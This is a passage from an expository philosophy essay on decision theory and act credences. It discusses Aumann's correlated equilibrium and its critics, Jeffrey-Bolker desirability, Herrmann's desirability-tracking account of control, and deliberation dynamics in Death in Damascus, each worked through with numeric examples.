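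- from yielding, 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 2 = 4
- from daring, 1/2 × 7 + 1/2 × 0 = 3.5

If the recruiter tells her to dare, the card must be the third, so Ben will yield. She gets 7 by daring and would get 6 by yielding. She therefore does best to follow whichever advice she gets, and by symmetry so does Ben. Each averages (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, more than the 14/3 (about 4.67) each would average in the mixed equilibrium.

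This arrangement is a correlated equilibrium, which means no player can gain by departing from the advice if the others follow theirs. The mixed equilibrium is a special case in which the two pieces of advice are independent. Ada yields with probability 2/3 in both arrangements, but the recruiter's cards do better because they link her choice to Ben's so that the two never dare together.

Correlated equilibria are also easier to calculate than Nash equilibria, because the conditions that define them are linear. Let a, b, c and d be the probabilities of both yielding, only Ben daring, only Ada daring, and both daring. Ada has no reason to ignore advice to yield if 6a + 2b ≥ 7a, or 2b ≥ a, and no reason to ignore advice to dare if c ≥ 2d. Ben's conditions are 2c ≥ a and b ≥ 2d. Any probabilities that satisfy all four conditions form a correlated equilibrium, and an analyst can search these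 for the one that is best for the pair. For example, with a = 1/2, b = c = 1/4 and d = 0, each candidate averages 5.25.

### States that include everyone's choices

Aumann's theorem does without the recruiter. It starts from a finite set of states, each a complete description of everything that any player might be uncertain about, including what each player does. Every player has an information partition, which divides the states into groups, or cells. A player knows which cell contains the true state but can't tell the states within it apart. Each player also has a prior, a probability for every state before any information comes in. Under the common prior assumption these priors are all the same. The same game then looks like this:

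| State | Prior | Ada | Ben | Ada's cell | Ben's cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | yields | yields | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | yields | dares | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | dares | yields | 3 | 1 and 3 |

Ada's cell stands for whatever she has learned or worked out that leads her to act as she does, perhaps something in the tone of the firm's last email. The model doesn't require anyone to have advised either player.

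Aumann also assumes that each player knows which act she chooses, which he calls a modest assumption. Formally, a player's act is the same at every state within each of her cells. A player is Bayes rational at a state if no other act would give her a higher expected utility, given her information there. Aumann's theorem is that if every player is Bayes rational at every state, the probabilities of the combinations of acts form a correlated equilibrium.

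The proof works cell by cell. Ada is rational in each of her cells, so her act there does at least as well, on average over the cell, as any substitute. A plan for departing from "advice" names one substitute for each act, so within a cell it always names the same one and can't do better than her act. Averaging over the cells, weighted by their probabilities, shows that the plan can't do better overall either, which is the definition of a correlated equilibrium. The converse is also true. Given any correlated equilibrium, taking the pack of cards as the set of states and letting each player's cells be the pieces of advice produces a model in which everyone is rational.

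If every player is rational at every state, then their rationality is common knowledge. Every state that a player considers possible is one where everyone is rational, so everyone knows that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

### Where Ada's indecision has gone

Before Ada has any information, the probability that she yields is 2/3, the sum of the probabilities of states 1 and 2. Once she has her information, that probability is 1 or 0, because she acts the same way in every state in her cell. At state 1, an outsider with only the prior thinks it 2/3 likely that Ada will yield, Ben, who can't tell state 1 from state 3, thinks it 1/2 likely, and Ada is certain. None of these probabilities describes someone who has the information she needs but is still deciding.

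The model also has no state in which Ada has the information that leads her to yield but dares instead. The analyst calculates that daring would have given her 3.5 by keeping the probabilities for Ben from her cell and replacing "yield" with "dare" in the utility table.

Aumann anticipates the worry that this takes away her freedom, as if the true state forced her to act as it specifies. He answers that the model describes the point of view of an outside observer. The observer doesn't know what the players will choose, so their choices vary from state to state, but the players can still choose whatever they want. The paper's motto is Robert Burns's wish for the power "to see oursels as ithers see us".

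The players can use this view too. Ada may know that she will yield, but Ben doesn't, and she has to allow for his ignorance when she works out what he will do. She therefore has to keep state 3 in her model even after she has ruled it out. On this account, she uses the 2/3 to reason about Ben, not to measure her own doubt. Aumann interprets randomness in games the same way. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the sides match. Each player knows what he will do, and the probabilities of 1/2 describe what the other believes about him. If a player can bind himself to a random device before seeing the result, Aumann counts the binding as an act, and the player knows that he has performed it.

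Aumann argues that a player learns about the other's choice from the information that leads her to act, not from her own choice. According to the prior, Ben yields half the time when Ada yields and always when she dares. If Ada's information is of the kind that leads her to yield, Ben is still as likely to yield as to dare if she dares instead, so she should compare an expected 4 from yielding with 3.5 from daring. If she read the prior's figures as the prospects attached to her two acts, she would compare 4 with a certain 7 and dare every time. Ben could reason in the same way, and both would lose their offers. Aumann's argument seems correct, and it shows how an observer's probabilities can be accurate and still mislead the person they describe if she uses them to choose.

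### Levi's objection

Levi takes up the theorem in *Prediction, Deliberation, and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997), starting from an argument by Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey. They held that a player should maximise expected utility given her probabilities for the other players' moves, and that no principle of rationality dictates those probabilities. It is an empirical question whether Ben is rational, or thinks that Ada is, and Ada may answer it from whatever she knows about him. Rational players could then finish a game without reaching any equilibrium. Aumann thought Kadane and Larkey had overlooked that a rational player must also take into account how the others reason about her.

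Levi's own complaint follows from his thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. As Rabinowicz reports it, Aumann's assumptions conflict with both versions of the thesis. A common prior over combinations of acts violates the strong version, which doesn't allow a player to have a probability for her own act. She can get one by adding up the probabilities of the combinations that contain the act, as in Ada's 1/3 + 1/3. The weak version requires every option to be a serious possibility for the player. But if rationality is common knowledge, Ada knows that she is rational, so when her information makes yielding the better act, she can infer that she won't dare, and daring is no longer a serious possibility for her.

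The objection to Ada's prior seems weaker than the objection to her certainty about her own choice. If she holds the 2/3 before she has her information, it is a forecast of a later choice, which Levi allows. Her certainty is harmless if she has already chosen, and Aumann may have intended nothing more, but then the model covers only the time before she has her information and the time after she has chosen, and omits her deliberation in between.

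Rabinowicz proposes a weaker version of common knowledge of rationality. Every player believes that every other player is rational, that the others believe this of everyone else, and so on, but no player has to believe it of herself. Ada can believe that Ben believes she is rational without taking a view on whether he is right. This seems sufficient for a single simultaneous choice, since she needs to predict only Ben's act. In a game with several moves, she may also have to predict her own later choices, and the weaker version does not require her to believe that those will be rational either. Rabinowicz knows of no similar repair for the common prior, and he allows that the strong thesis may cause real trouble there. Levi thinks it is urgent to ask whether game theory can manage without either assumption.

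### Keeping the player's own act out of her beliefs

Gilboa's *Can Free Choice Be Known?* (1993) reaches a similar conclusion from the prisoner's dilemma between identical players, the problem the psychological twins faced. Gilboa thinks the example points to a possible inconsistency in the standard way of formalising knowledge and decision, whether or not the argument that such players should cooperate is sound. He recommends that a formal account of choice avoid assuming that a player knows what she will choose, since a player who already knows this has no options left to compare.

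Like Levi's ban, the restriction does not apply to later choices. *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* (Bonanno 2020) quotes a passage in which Gilboa treats tomorrow's decision as belonging to a different "agent" of the same person. Gilboa excludes beliefs about a choice only within what he calls an "atom of decision", the moment of making that choice.

Bonanno builds a model that meets this requirement while still recording acts in the states. For every act available to the agent, there must be a world the agent considers possible in which he takes that act. In Bonanno's example, Bob wants a hot shower in an Italian hotel. One tap is unlabelled and the other is marked "c", which stands for *caldo* (hot), but Bob thinks it means "cold". He considers two worlds possible. In one he turns the unlabelled tap and gets hot water, and in the other he turns the labelled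 tap and gets cold. He is rational if he turns the unlabelled tap, although he will be disappointed. But since he doesn't yet know which tap he will turn, he can't know that he will choose rationally. Bonanno accepts this as unavoidable in a model of beliefs before a choice.

The same treatment would give Ada four worlds when her information favours yielding, one for each combination of her act and Ben's. Whichever act she chooses, Ben is equally likely to yield or dare, so the expected payoffs of 4 and 3.5 both come from worlds she regards as possible. One of these is the world in which both dare, to which the analyst gave zero probability. He could leave it out because he knew how she would respond to her information, but she needs it to decide how to respond. Bonanno's requirement keeps her acts open without assigning them probabilities, so it can represent that she hasn't decided but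 not that she is leaning towards yielding.

The analyst can keep his theorem even if Ada's beliefs don't cover her own act. In Aumann's original definition of correlated equilibrium, from 1974, the states describe only the result of a random device. Each player learns something about the result and may then take any act she likes. Aumann shows that this definition and the later one allow the same probabilities for combinations of acts. The analyst can therefore treat Ada's act as her response to a state, much as Savage would, and calculate the 2/3 himself. Ada could calculate it too, if she were sure how she would respond to each thing she might learn.

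### Who has to hold the model

Aumann writes that each player uses only her own prior and partition to reach a decision, and that whether she knows the others' makes no difference to the result. She doesn't even need all of her own prior. When Ada yields, she acts on her belief that Ben is equally likely to yield or dare, and the 2/3 probability of her own yielding plays no part in the decision. The theorem requires that all the players' beliefs about one another can be derived from a single set of probabilities over the states, but an analyst can hold those probabilities in place of the players.

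The common prior is a strong requirement, however. If the players may have different priors, the same proof gives only what Aumann calls a subjective correlated equilibrium, which rules out very little. He describes a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and each has an obviously safe strategy. If both play safe, the row player wins 1. With different priors, both can avoid their safe strategies, be rational at every state, and each expect to win 3 from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Proposition 3.11* likewise uses the common prior only for the objective version of the result.

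Aumann defends the common prior by arguing that people with different information may assign different probabilities, but people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for doing so. *Why the Empty Shells Were Not Fired* (Gilboa 1992) describes a bolder argument that Aumann included in an earlier draft and later withdrew. The draft traced players back to a point before they had learned anything, even which genes they had. At that point they would be "empty shells", reasoners with nothing to distinguish them, so they would have to share a prior.

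Aumann himself found the flaw, which is that two shells could contain exactly the same sentences and still disagree if one of the sentences was "I am more likely than the other to become player 1". Replacing "I" with a name in every sentence doesn't solve this, because each shell then needs to know which name is its own in order to know whose utility to maximise, and this knowledge makes the shells different again. Gilboa adds that a shell without this knowledge could never acquire it. A radio announcement that the shell by the window is David doesn't help a shell that doesn't know it is by the window. An observer's description of Ada and Ben can likewise be complete without marking either of them as "me", but Ada can't use it until she knows which of the two she is.

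Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, denies that equilibrium follows from the Bayesian view. He argues that if the states only record what each player believes, what she believes about the others' beliefs, and so on, then the stage before anyone has information is meaningless, and so is the assumption that everyone shared a prior at that stage. If the stage is supposed to be real, he considers the theory distinctly un-Bayesian, and he also finds the players' beliefs about their own acts problematic. Lecouteux (2018), in *Bayesian game theorists and non-Bayesian players*, agrees that the priors are a mathematical artefact and not beliefs the players hold.

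These criticisms weaken Aumann's larger claim that equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of regarding the players as Bayesians, because that claim depends on rational players really sharing the common prior. They don't affect the mathematics. If the prior belongs to the analyst, he can use the theorem to identify which forecasts of the game are compatible with all the players being rational and having mutually consistent beliefs.

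This model is useful to an analyst because one distribution gives him the probability of every outcome, and the partitions give him the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs without an endless chain of guesses. For instance, when Ada yields, she thinks Ben is equally likely to be sure she will yield or to think it a toss-up. In the mixed equilibrium, she would know exactly what he believed about her. Nau and McCardle (1990) also move the test of rationality outside the players. They require that the players' choices, taken together, never let an outside observer make a sure profit by betting against them, and from this they derive correlated equilibrium with a weaker assumption about common priors.

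## Giving acts and events one set of probabilities

In Aumann's model, an analyst can hold the probabilities on the players' behalf, but in the theory Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, the agent holds them herself. Ada has a single set of probabilities that covers both "I accept the job" and "the team would thrive". Ethan Bolker worked out much of the mathematics, so the theory is usually named after both men.

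Jeffrey gives up Savage's separation of states, acts and consequences and treats all three as propositions. Ada has a credence in each proposition and a view of how good it would be for that proposition to be true. The propositions form an algebra, which means that if Ada can consider A and B, she can also consider "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". An act is a proposition that she can make true if she pleases.

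### Desirability

The desirability of a proposition, U, is the expected value of the world given that the proposition is true. To calculate it, divide the proposition into the different ways it could be true, S1, S2 and so on, and weight the value of each by its probability given the proposition:

U(A) = the sum of U(A and Si) × P(Si | A)

Suppose Ada agrees with her friend that she is 70% likely to accept, and thinks that her choice makes no difference to how the team does. Her probabilities are then as follows, with desirabilities in brackets:

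| | The team would thrive | The team would fold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| I accept | 0.42 (1) | 0.28 (0) | 0.7 |
| I decline | 0.18 (0.5) | 0.12 (0.5) | 0.3 |

If Ada accepts, the probability that the team thrives is 0.42/0.7 = 0.6, so the desirability of accepting is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The desirability of declining is 0.5. Both figures match Savage's table. Ada now also has an overall credence of 0.28 that she will see the team fold from the inside, a figure Savage's table left blank. "The team would thrive" has a desirability too, (0.42 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.5)/0.6 = 0.85, whereas Savage's states have no utility. Even the certainty "I accept or I decline" has a desirability, 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57, which is how well Ada expects things to go overall. Accepting is above this figure and declining is below it, so learning that she accepts would be slightly good news and learning that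 she declines would be slightly bad news.

Bolker's version of the formula is U(A) = v(A)/P(A), where v(A) is the contribution that A makes to the overall 0.57. For accepting, this is 0.42/0.7 = 0.6. Ada's act credence appears in the formula but cancels out. If she thought herself only 10% likely to accept, the ratio would be 0.06/0.1, which is still 0.6. In *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, Herrmann (2023) admits that this is an underwhelming role for act credences, and it doesn't refute Spohn's claim that they can't affect the ranking of options. But act credences do affect what Ada should hope for. At 10%, the desirability of "the team would thrive" drops from 0.85 to 0.55, because she probably won't be there to enjoy it.

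Like Savage, Jeffrey and Bolker derive the numbers from preferences, in this case among propositions. One of their two main axioms, averaging, requires "A or B" to rank between A and B when the two are incompatible and one is better. The other, impartiality, provides a test for equal probability. Suppose Ada is indifferent between two incompatible propositions and joins a better third one to each with "or". If she is still indifferent, the original two must be equally likely. The axiom requires the test to give the same result whichever third proposition she uses.

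Preferences that satisfy the axioms still don't determine the probabilities completely. Ada would rank every proposition exactly as she does now if she were 72% likely to accept, 77% confident that the team would thrive, and valued staying at 0.77 and accepting at 0.83. To leave only one set of probabilities, Herrmann assumes further conditions, such as utilities with no upper or lower limit, or extra judgements about which propositions are more likely. Under those conditions, Ada's preferences reveal her act credence, since 0.57 lies seven tenths of the way from 0.5 to 0.6. But these are preferences about how things turn out, and she couldn't display them by choosing, because she can't choose "I accept or I decline" over accepting.

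### Richness and austerity

In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) compare this theory with Savage's using two requirements, richness and austerity. They offer these as one way to state precisely what an embedded agent needs. Richness requires a model to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including those about herself. Austerity requires it to include only what she thinks is genuinely possible. Both depend on Ada's own beliefs, so the model may contain ghosts if she believes in them.

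Savage's framework fails the first requirement because it assigns no probability to "I accept", and the second because it requires Ada to rank acts she thinks are impossible. Jeffrey's example of such an act is a gamble that leads to nuclear war if a coin lands heads and to fine weather if it lands tails. To take the gamble seriously, a person would have to change her mind about what causes wars, and her ranking would then reveal little about her original beliefs.

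Jeffrey needs preferences only among propositions built with "not", "and" and "or", which have their own probabilities. Herrmann shows that this makes a practical difference. He would rather receive a billion Canadian dollars than have fine weather next week. In Savage's framework, he must therefore prefer a gamble between war and the billion to the same gamble with fine weather in place of the billion. In Jeffrey's, he can prefer "war or fine weather" to "war or a billion dollars". Suppose the probability is one in a thousand for war, one in a million for the billion, and a half for fine weather. Then if "war or a billion dollars" is true, there is almost certainly a war.

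A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* replies that Savage's framework can be rich too, if we stretch the meanings of "state" and "act". This is true in that Ada's act can be a state in her friend's table. But Ada can't use that table to choose, because it has no row for accepting.

The requirements apply to the framework that represents Ada's beliefs and values, and do not determine which rule she should use to choose. Jeffrey used the rule of evidential decision theory, which is to choose the most desirable option, but James Joyce and others have built causal decision theory into the same framework.

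The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Jeffrey's agent seems to assess her own options from a third-person perspective, and calls this arguably a weakness, though perhaps one without consequences. Ada has a credence and a desirability for accepting, just as she has for rain on Friday, and neither number shows that accepting is up to her.

### Where the list of options comes from

Herrmann identifies this as a gap in the theory. Jeffrey wrote that deliberation includes identifying one's options, but his theory only ranks them, so someone outside the model has to supply the list. Ada's figures show why the list is necessary. "The team would thrive" has a higher desirability (0.85) than accepting (0.6), but she can't simply choose that the team thrive.

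Herrmann wants to recover the list from Ada's own probabilities and desirabilities, whereas a different approach asks what she would do if her state of mind were different. Herrmann thinks that control, like chance on one well-known view, is a feature of a person's uncertainty and not of the world. In any single possible world, Ada either accepts or declines, and that world contains no second act she could have done. But across all the worlds she considers possible, her acts may follow a pattern that the weather doesn't.

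Ada's acts depend on what she learns is best, a pattern Herrmann calls desirability tracking. If she controls whether she accepts, then learning something that makes declining more desirable should also make declining more probable. She doesn't control the rain, so nothing she learns about its advantages will make it more likely.

### Complete control

To state the condition, Herrmann distinguishes a piece of evidence E from L(E), the event that E is everything the agent learns. L(E) implies E, but E can be true without her finding out. A set of alternatives, exactly one of which is true, is strongly desirability tracking if for each alternative Ai there is some evidence Ei she might learn such that:

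1. U(Ai | Ei) > U(Aj | Ei) for every other alternative Aj
2. P(Ai | L(Ei)) = 1

In words, some possible evidence would make Ai the best alternative, and if she learned it, she would be certain to do Ai. Herrmann also requires that if any possible learning event would make an alternative best, she would then be certain to do it. The evidence may be empty, in which case she learns nothing new.

Ada is still working out how much she values staying, so suppose she is unsure whether she would miss her present work. Jeffrey's theory lets us divide any proposition further, so the value of 0.6 for accepting can be a weighted average of 0.65 if she wouldn't miss it and 0.3 if she would. Staying is worth 0.5 either way. She will think about it until Friday, and if she learns nothing new, she will accept.

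| Would she miss her work? | What she learns by Friday | Probability | What she does | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing new | 0.6 | Accepts | 0.65 |
| Yes | Nothing new | 0.1 | Accepts | 0.3 |
| Yes | That she would miss it | 0.3 | Declines | 0.5 |

The probability of accepting is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and its desirability is (0.6 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.3)/0.7 = 0.6, as before. The strong condition holds. If she learns that she would miss her work, declining is worth 0.5 and accepting 0.3, so she is certain to decline. If she learns nothing, accepting is better, so she is certain to accept. Her 0.7 is now her credence that accepting will look better when she has finished deliberating.

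"The team would thrive" fails the test. It is more desirable than the team's folding, but if she learns nothing new, its probability stays at 0.6 instead of rising to 1.

The comparison in the first clause depends on the middle row of the table. If Ada were certain to notice whenever she would miss her work, there would be no world in which she would miss it but accepts anyway. The desirability of accepting, given that she would miss it, would then be undefined, and so would the comparison. Herrmann runs into this problem with his own example, in which the titan Hyperion is deciding whether to fight Apollo. He solves it for the default option by letting the evidence for that option be empty. For the other option, Ada still needs some chance of overlooking the truth. She therefore counts as controlling her choice only if she might fail to know herself, which is odd.

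The condition also implies that if Ada must answer at once and can learn nothing more, she is already certain that she will choose the best option and so has no decision to make. Herrmann accepts this and attributes all uncertainty about a choice the agent fully controls to something she may still learn.

### Trying

People often have less than complete control. Jeffrey described acts that only change the probabilities of several outcomes, and in the simplest case, with one good and one bad outcome, he spoke of trying. Herrmann's weaker condition for two alternatives keeps the first clause and changes the second to:

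P(Ai | L(Ei)) > P(Ai | Ei)

The weak condition requires that the agent be more likely to choose the better alternative if she learns the evidence than if the evidence is merely true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Ada will lose her nerve on the phone and accept even after realising that she would miss her work. If she would miss it, the probability that she declines is 0.27/0.4, or about 0.68. If she also realises this, the probability is 0.9. The weak condition therefore holds, but the strong one fails because 0.9 is less than 1. Herrmann suggests treating the would-be marathon runner, who may give up, as another agent with only weak control over what she does, in her case whether she runs.

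With three or more alternatives, making the best one more likely might not help. Suppose they are worth 10, 9 and 0, and their probabilities change from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The best alternative has become more likely, but the expected value has dropped from 8.5 to 6.8 because the worst has gained even more. Herrmann therefore adds a third clause for what Jeffrey called probabilistic acts:

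P(Aj | L(Ei)) ≤ P(Aj | Ei) for every other alternative Aj

Learning can also help or harm Ada apart from its effect on her choice. For example, realising that she would miss her work may upset her, or help her with a later decision. To exclude such effects, Herrmann defines a "surgical" version, which also requires U(Ai | Ei) = U(Ai | L(Ei)). The alternative is then worth the same whether or not she learns the evidence, so learning improves her prospects only by changing what she is likely to do.

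His most general condition, which doesn't mention alternatives, requires U(L(E)) > U(E) for every E she might learn. This means she expects to do better if she learns E than if E is merely true. In Ada's case, "I would miss my work" has a desirability of 0.45, and learning it has a desirability of 0.5, because she then declines. But someone who just enjoys knowing things could satisfy this condition without controlling anything.

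### Is tracking enough for control?

Herrmann leaves open whether the other conditions are sufficient for control or only signs of it, though he later treats them as sufficient. He compares them with the principle of reflection, which requires a person's present credence to equal the credence she expects to have later. A person who expects to learn rationally will satisfy reflection, but she might also satisfy it by accident without expecting to learn rationally.

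A friend of Ada's could easily meet the strong condition by accident. Suppose the friend cares only about Ada's welfare and values every outcome exactly as she does, and Ada tells the friend whatever she realises as soon as she realises it. The friend's probabilities and desirabilities then match those in Ada's table. If the friend learns that Ada would miss her work, declining becomes the better alternative and the friend becomes certain that Ada will decline. By the strong condition, the friend counts as controlling Ada's choice, even though they can only watch. The test distinguishes Ada from a friend with different values, but it can't by itself distinguish deciding from prediction by someone who shares Ada's values.

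Herrmann considers two additions. One comes from Ramsey, who wrote that an agent's present choice is irrelevant to past events for her, though it may be a sign of them to someone else. This addition would exclude the friend, but it would also exclude Ada, since declining is a sign that she has realised she would miss her work. Herrmann rejects it as far too restrictive, for reasons he takes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed.

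The other addition replaces ordinary conditional probabilities with causal ones, so that the agent's learning has to bring about the better act. This seems more promising because it excludes the friend, whose learning doesn't make Ada decline. Both result from Ada's own realisation. But it would not exclude every impostor. In Hieronymi's example, neuroscientists control a person through a chip in her brain and promise never to make her do anything out of character. Suppose they read what she has learned and make her do whatever she would rank highest. What she learns then brings about the best act, but the neuroscientists have made the decision.

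It is also doubtful that tracking is necessary. Herrmann thinks an agent who fails the test doesn't regard the alternatives as under her control. In Hieronymi's happy cases, where Ada is certain of a choice she still has to make, she fails the strong condition because no evidence she thinks she might learn would lead her to decline. An exact tie raises a similar problem. If two start dates are equally good for Ada, neither is ever strictly better, so Herrmann says the world settles which she picks, and she controls only whether she picks one of the two. Most people would say that she chose the date, even if she had no reason to prefer it.

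### What Ada's 0.7 now measures

The friend's original 0.7 wasn't based on the case for taking the job. Ada's 0.7 now depends on what she might discover and how that would change the comparison. This brings it closer to the view of her future that Hieronymi thinks comes with a decision. It also makes sense of Ada's remark that she doesn't know yet, since she doesn't know how her deliberation will turn out.

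But the uncertainty in the table is about whether she would miss her work. In Hansson's terms, the model replaces agentive uncertainty with epistemic uncertainty. If a former colleague could reliably tell her that she would miss it, she would have nothing left to decide. The model also can't represent someone who has weighed everything but not yet made up her mind. If she has finished comparing the options and finds accepting better, it gives accepting a probability of 1, even if she still hasn't said yes.

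Herrmann has a partial answer. He counts the result of a calculation in Ada's head as evidence, and he lets her consider possibilities that a perfect reasoner would rule out, so the model can represent her while she is still comparing the options. This covers much of what people do when they deliberate. The model fits less well if, when Ada asks how much her present work matters to her, she is partly deciding how much it will matter. She then makes the answer true, but the table represents it as a fact she might overlook. So the model captures her uncertainty to the extent that deliberating is a form of inquiry, and otherwise replaces it with uncertainty about her values.

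### Between the two sides on act credences

Herrmann uses this account to take a position between those who ban act credences and those who welcome them. He agrees with Rabinowicz and Hájek that the offer of a bet can change the credence it is meant to measure, and adds that this change is an example of desirability tracking. Spohn complains that act credences have no use. Herrmann replies that a model needs them to identify which propositions are options, even though they cancel out when the agent ranks those options.

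He also concedes to Levi that once Ada has taken all her evidence into account, she will be certain that she will choose the best option and will no longer consider the others possible. Levi calls this point the moment of truth. Herrmann notes that the argument doesn't depend on bets. The philosopher Frederic Schick showed that an agent who knows her options, her final ranking and her own rule for choosing can work out what she will do, even if the rule isn't rational.

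Joyce and Hájek reply that Ada can be certain she won't do something and still be able to do it. According to Joyce, Ada controls her evidence about her own acts, because it consists of what she decides. If she changed her mind, her evidence that she will accept would disappear. Herrmann objects that Ada gives changing her mind a probability of zero. A power she is certain she will never use makes no difference to how she expects the world to go, so including it violates austerity. Levi and Spohn violate richness instead, by leaving her credences about her own acts out of the model.

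Herrmann avoids both by spreading the decision over time. While Ada is deliberating, her act credence lies between 0 and 1, and it changes as she learns. When she has finished, it is 0 or 1. She never has all her evidence while her choice is still open. Levi distinguishes rational agents, who apply principles of choice to their own options, from rational automata, which can predict their own choices. Herrmann is content to be an automaton in this sense and suggests that we may have to accept this if we see ourselves as part of nature.

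One drawback of austerity is that it loses a distinction Hájek's view preserves, between what an agent won't do and what she can't do. Suppose Ada is certain that she won't sing her answer to the firm, though she easily could, and certain that she won't give it in Finnish, because she doesn't speak any. Austerity excludes both possibilities from her model, so the model can't represent the difference between them. This seems to be a real difference, and one that she knows about. Herrmann's criticism of Joyce and Hájek is therefore only as strong as the case for austerity.

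### Possibilities that are gone

Commenters on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* raise a related worry about counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had gone differently. People often say things like "I should have taken the other job", but it is hard to see what this could mean in a model that contains only what the agent still thinks possible.

Herrmann answers, in the dissertation and again in the discussion of the post, that such remarks are really about the future. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one containing $100 and the other empty, and finds out after each choice what was in both. "I should have gone into room B" helps her if the contents of this pair of rooms are a clue to what the next pair will contain. On this view, the remark is a rough way of learning for later choices, and it doesn't require that she could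 have chosen differently.

One commenter doubts that this works for two puzzles about prediction. In the first, transparent Newcomb, a reliable predictor sets out two open boxes. One holds $1,000. The predictor puts a million dollars in the other only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the $1,000. An agent who saw the million would be certain that it was there, so she would gain by taking both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the second box empty, so she gets $1,000. The commenter asks whether an austere agent accepts this result in the first round and learns to behave differently in later ones.

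That might work if there are later rounds. The second puzzle, counterfactual mugging, is harder to treat this way if it happens only once. Someone tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicted that she would pay on tails. Before the toss, she considers both outcomes possible and can place a high value on a policy of paying. After the coin lands tails, her model gives heads a probability of zero, so she no longer has any reason to pay.

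## Credences that change while the agent deliberates

On Herrmann's account, Ada's act credence changes when she learns something about her values, but the change doesn't affect how accepting and declining compare, because her being likely to accept isn't evidence about the team. In other decisions, the agent's choice is evidence about the circumstances she is choosing in. A change in what she expects to do can then change which act looks better, which can change what she expects to do again.

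### An appointment with Death

The standard example is a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. Armendt (2019) quotes it in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

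Gibbard and Harper make this a decision problem by letting the man know how Death works. Weeks ahead, Death predicts which city the man will be in and writes its name in an appointment book. The man dies if he is in that city on the day and survives otherwise. The book already names a city, so nothing he does now can change the entry. But the predictions are usually right, so if he goes to a city, that is strong evidence that the book names it.

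Suppose Death predicts correctly 90% of the time, whichever city the man chooses. Survival is worth 10 to him and the journey to Aleppo costs 1. These are the payoffs that Khan (2023) uses in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*:

| | The book says Damascus | The book says Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Let p be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that the book says Aleppo is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. Causal decision theory uses this one figure to assess both acts, since neither act affects the book:

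- Aleppo: 9 × (0.9 − 0.8p) − 1 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 8 − 8p
- Damascus: 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p

The more confident he is that he will choose one city, the better the other looks. If he is 70% confident that he will go to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 2.4 and Damascus 6.6, so he should stay in Damascus. But once he expects to stay, and p has fallen to, say, 0.1, Aleppo is worth 7.2 and Damascus 1.8, so he should go.

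Evidential decision theory avoids this because it uses a different probability for each act. If he goes, the book probably lists Aleppo, so going is worth 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. If he stays, it probably lists Damascus, so staying is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. He should therefore stay and save the fare. Neither sum uses his act credence.

### Adjusting the credence step by step

Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a process in which an agent repeatedly adjusts his credences about which act he will do. At each step, the agent uses his current credences to evaluate each act, and becomes more confident that he will do an act if it is better than the status quo. The status quo is the average value of his acts, weighted by his credence that he will do each. Armendt reports that Skyrms describes rules for adjusting credences in this way as rules that "seek the good".

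Wolfgang Schwarz's online simulator, *Deliberation Dynamics* (2008), uses one of these rules. An act's "covetability" is the amount by which it beats the status quo, or zero if it doesn't. The new credence in an act is

(k × old credence + covetability of the act) / (k + total covetability of all the acts)

where k is a constant that sets how cautiously the agent moves. At p = 0.7 the status quo is 0.7 × 2.4 + 0.3 × 6.6 = 3.66. Staying beats this by 2.94 and going doesn't beat it at all. If k is 10, the man's credence in going falls to 7/12.94, or 0.54. Further steps take it to 0.50, 0.47 and 0.46, and it settles towards 0.4375, where both acts are worth 4.5. Had he started below 0.4375, he would have moved up to it. A more reliable Death shifts this resting point only slightly, to about 0.449 at 99%. (Khan gives 0.474 for that case, but at 0.474 staying is worth about 4.7 and going about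 4.3, so the acts aren't yet level.)

A man who overcorrects may never settle on a credence. If k is 1, his credence goes from 0.7 to 0.18, then to 0.81, and keeps swinging. Armendt notes that continuous adjustment is certain to converge in this problem, but that an agent who adjusts in separate steps may need to make smaller corrections as he goes.

Ada's case is much simpler. If she is 70% confident that she will accept, the value of her status quo is 0.57, the same value Jeffrey's theory gave for "I accept or I decline". Accepting is worth 0.03 more than that, so she becomes more confident that she will accept. Her confidence doesn't affect the value of accepting (0.6) or declining (0.5), so accepting still looks better, and her credence climbs towards 1.

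Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, shows that self-knowledge can determine a resting point without step-by-step adjustment. Suppose the man knows that he will choose an act that is best by his credences when he chooses, and that he will learn nothing more before then. If p were 0.7, he could work out that staying is better and that he will therefore stay, so p would have to be 0. At 0, going is better, so p would have to be 1, and at 1 staying is better again. He can keep p unchanged only at 0.4375, where the two acts are equally good and he knows only that he will do one of them. Skyrms's own example is a "mean demon" who predicts an agent's choice perfectly and fines her 50 if she does one act and 100 if she does the other. Her credences must be 2/3 for the act with the smaller fine and 1/3 for the other, which make her expected loss the same either way.

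This is a problem for Herrmann's view that an agent who has finished deliberating is certain of doing the best act. The man can't be certain of that, because being certain of either act would make the other one best.

### When deliberation removes the evidence

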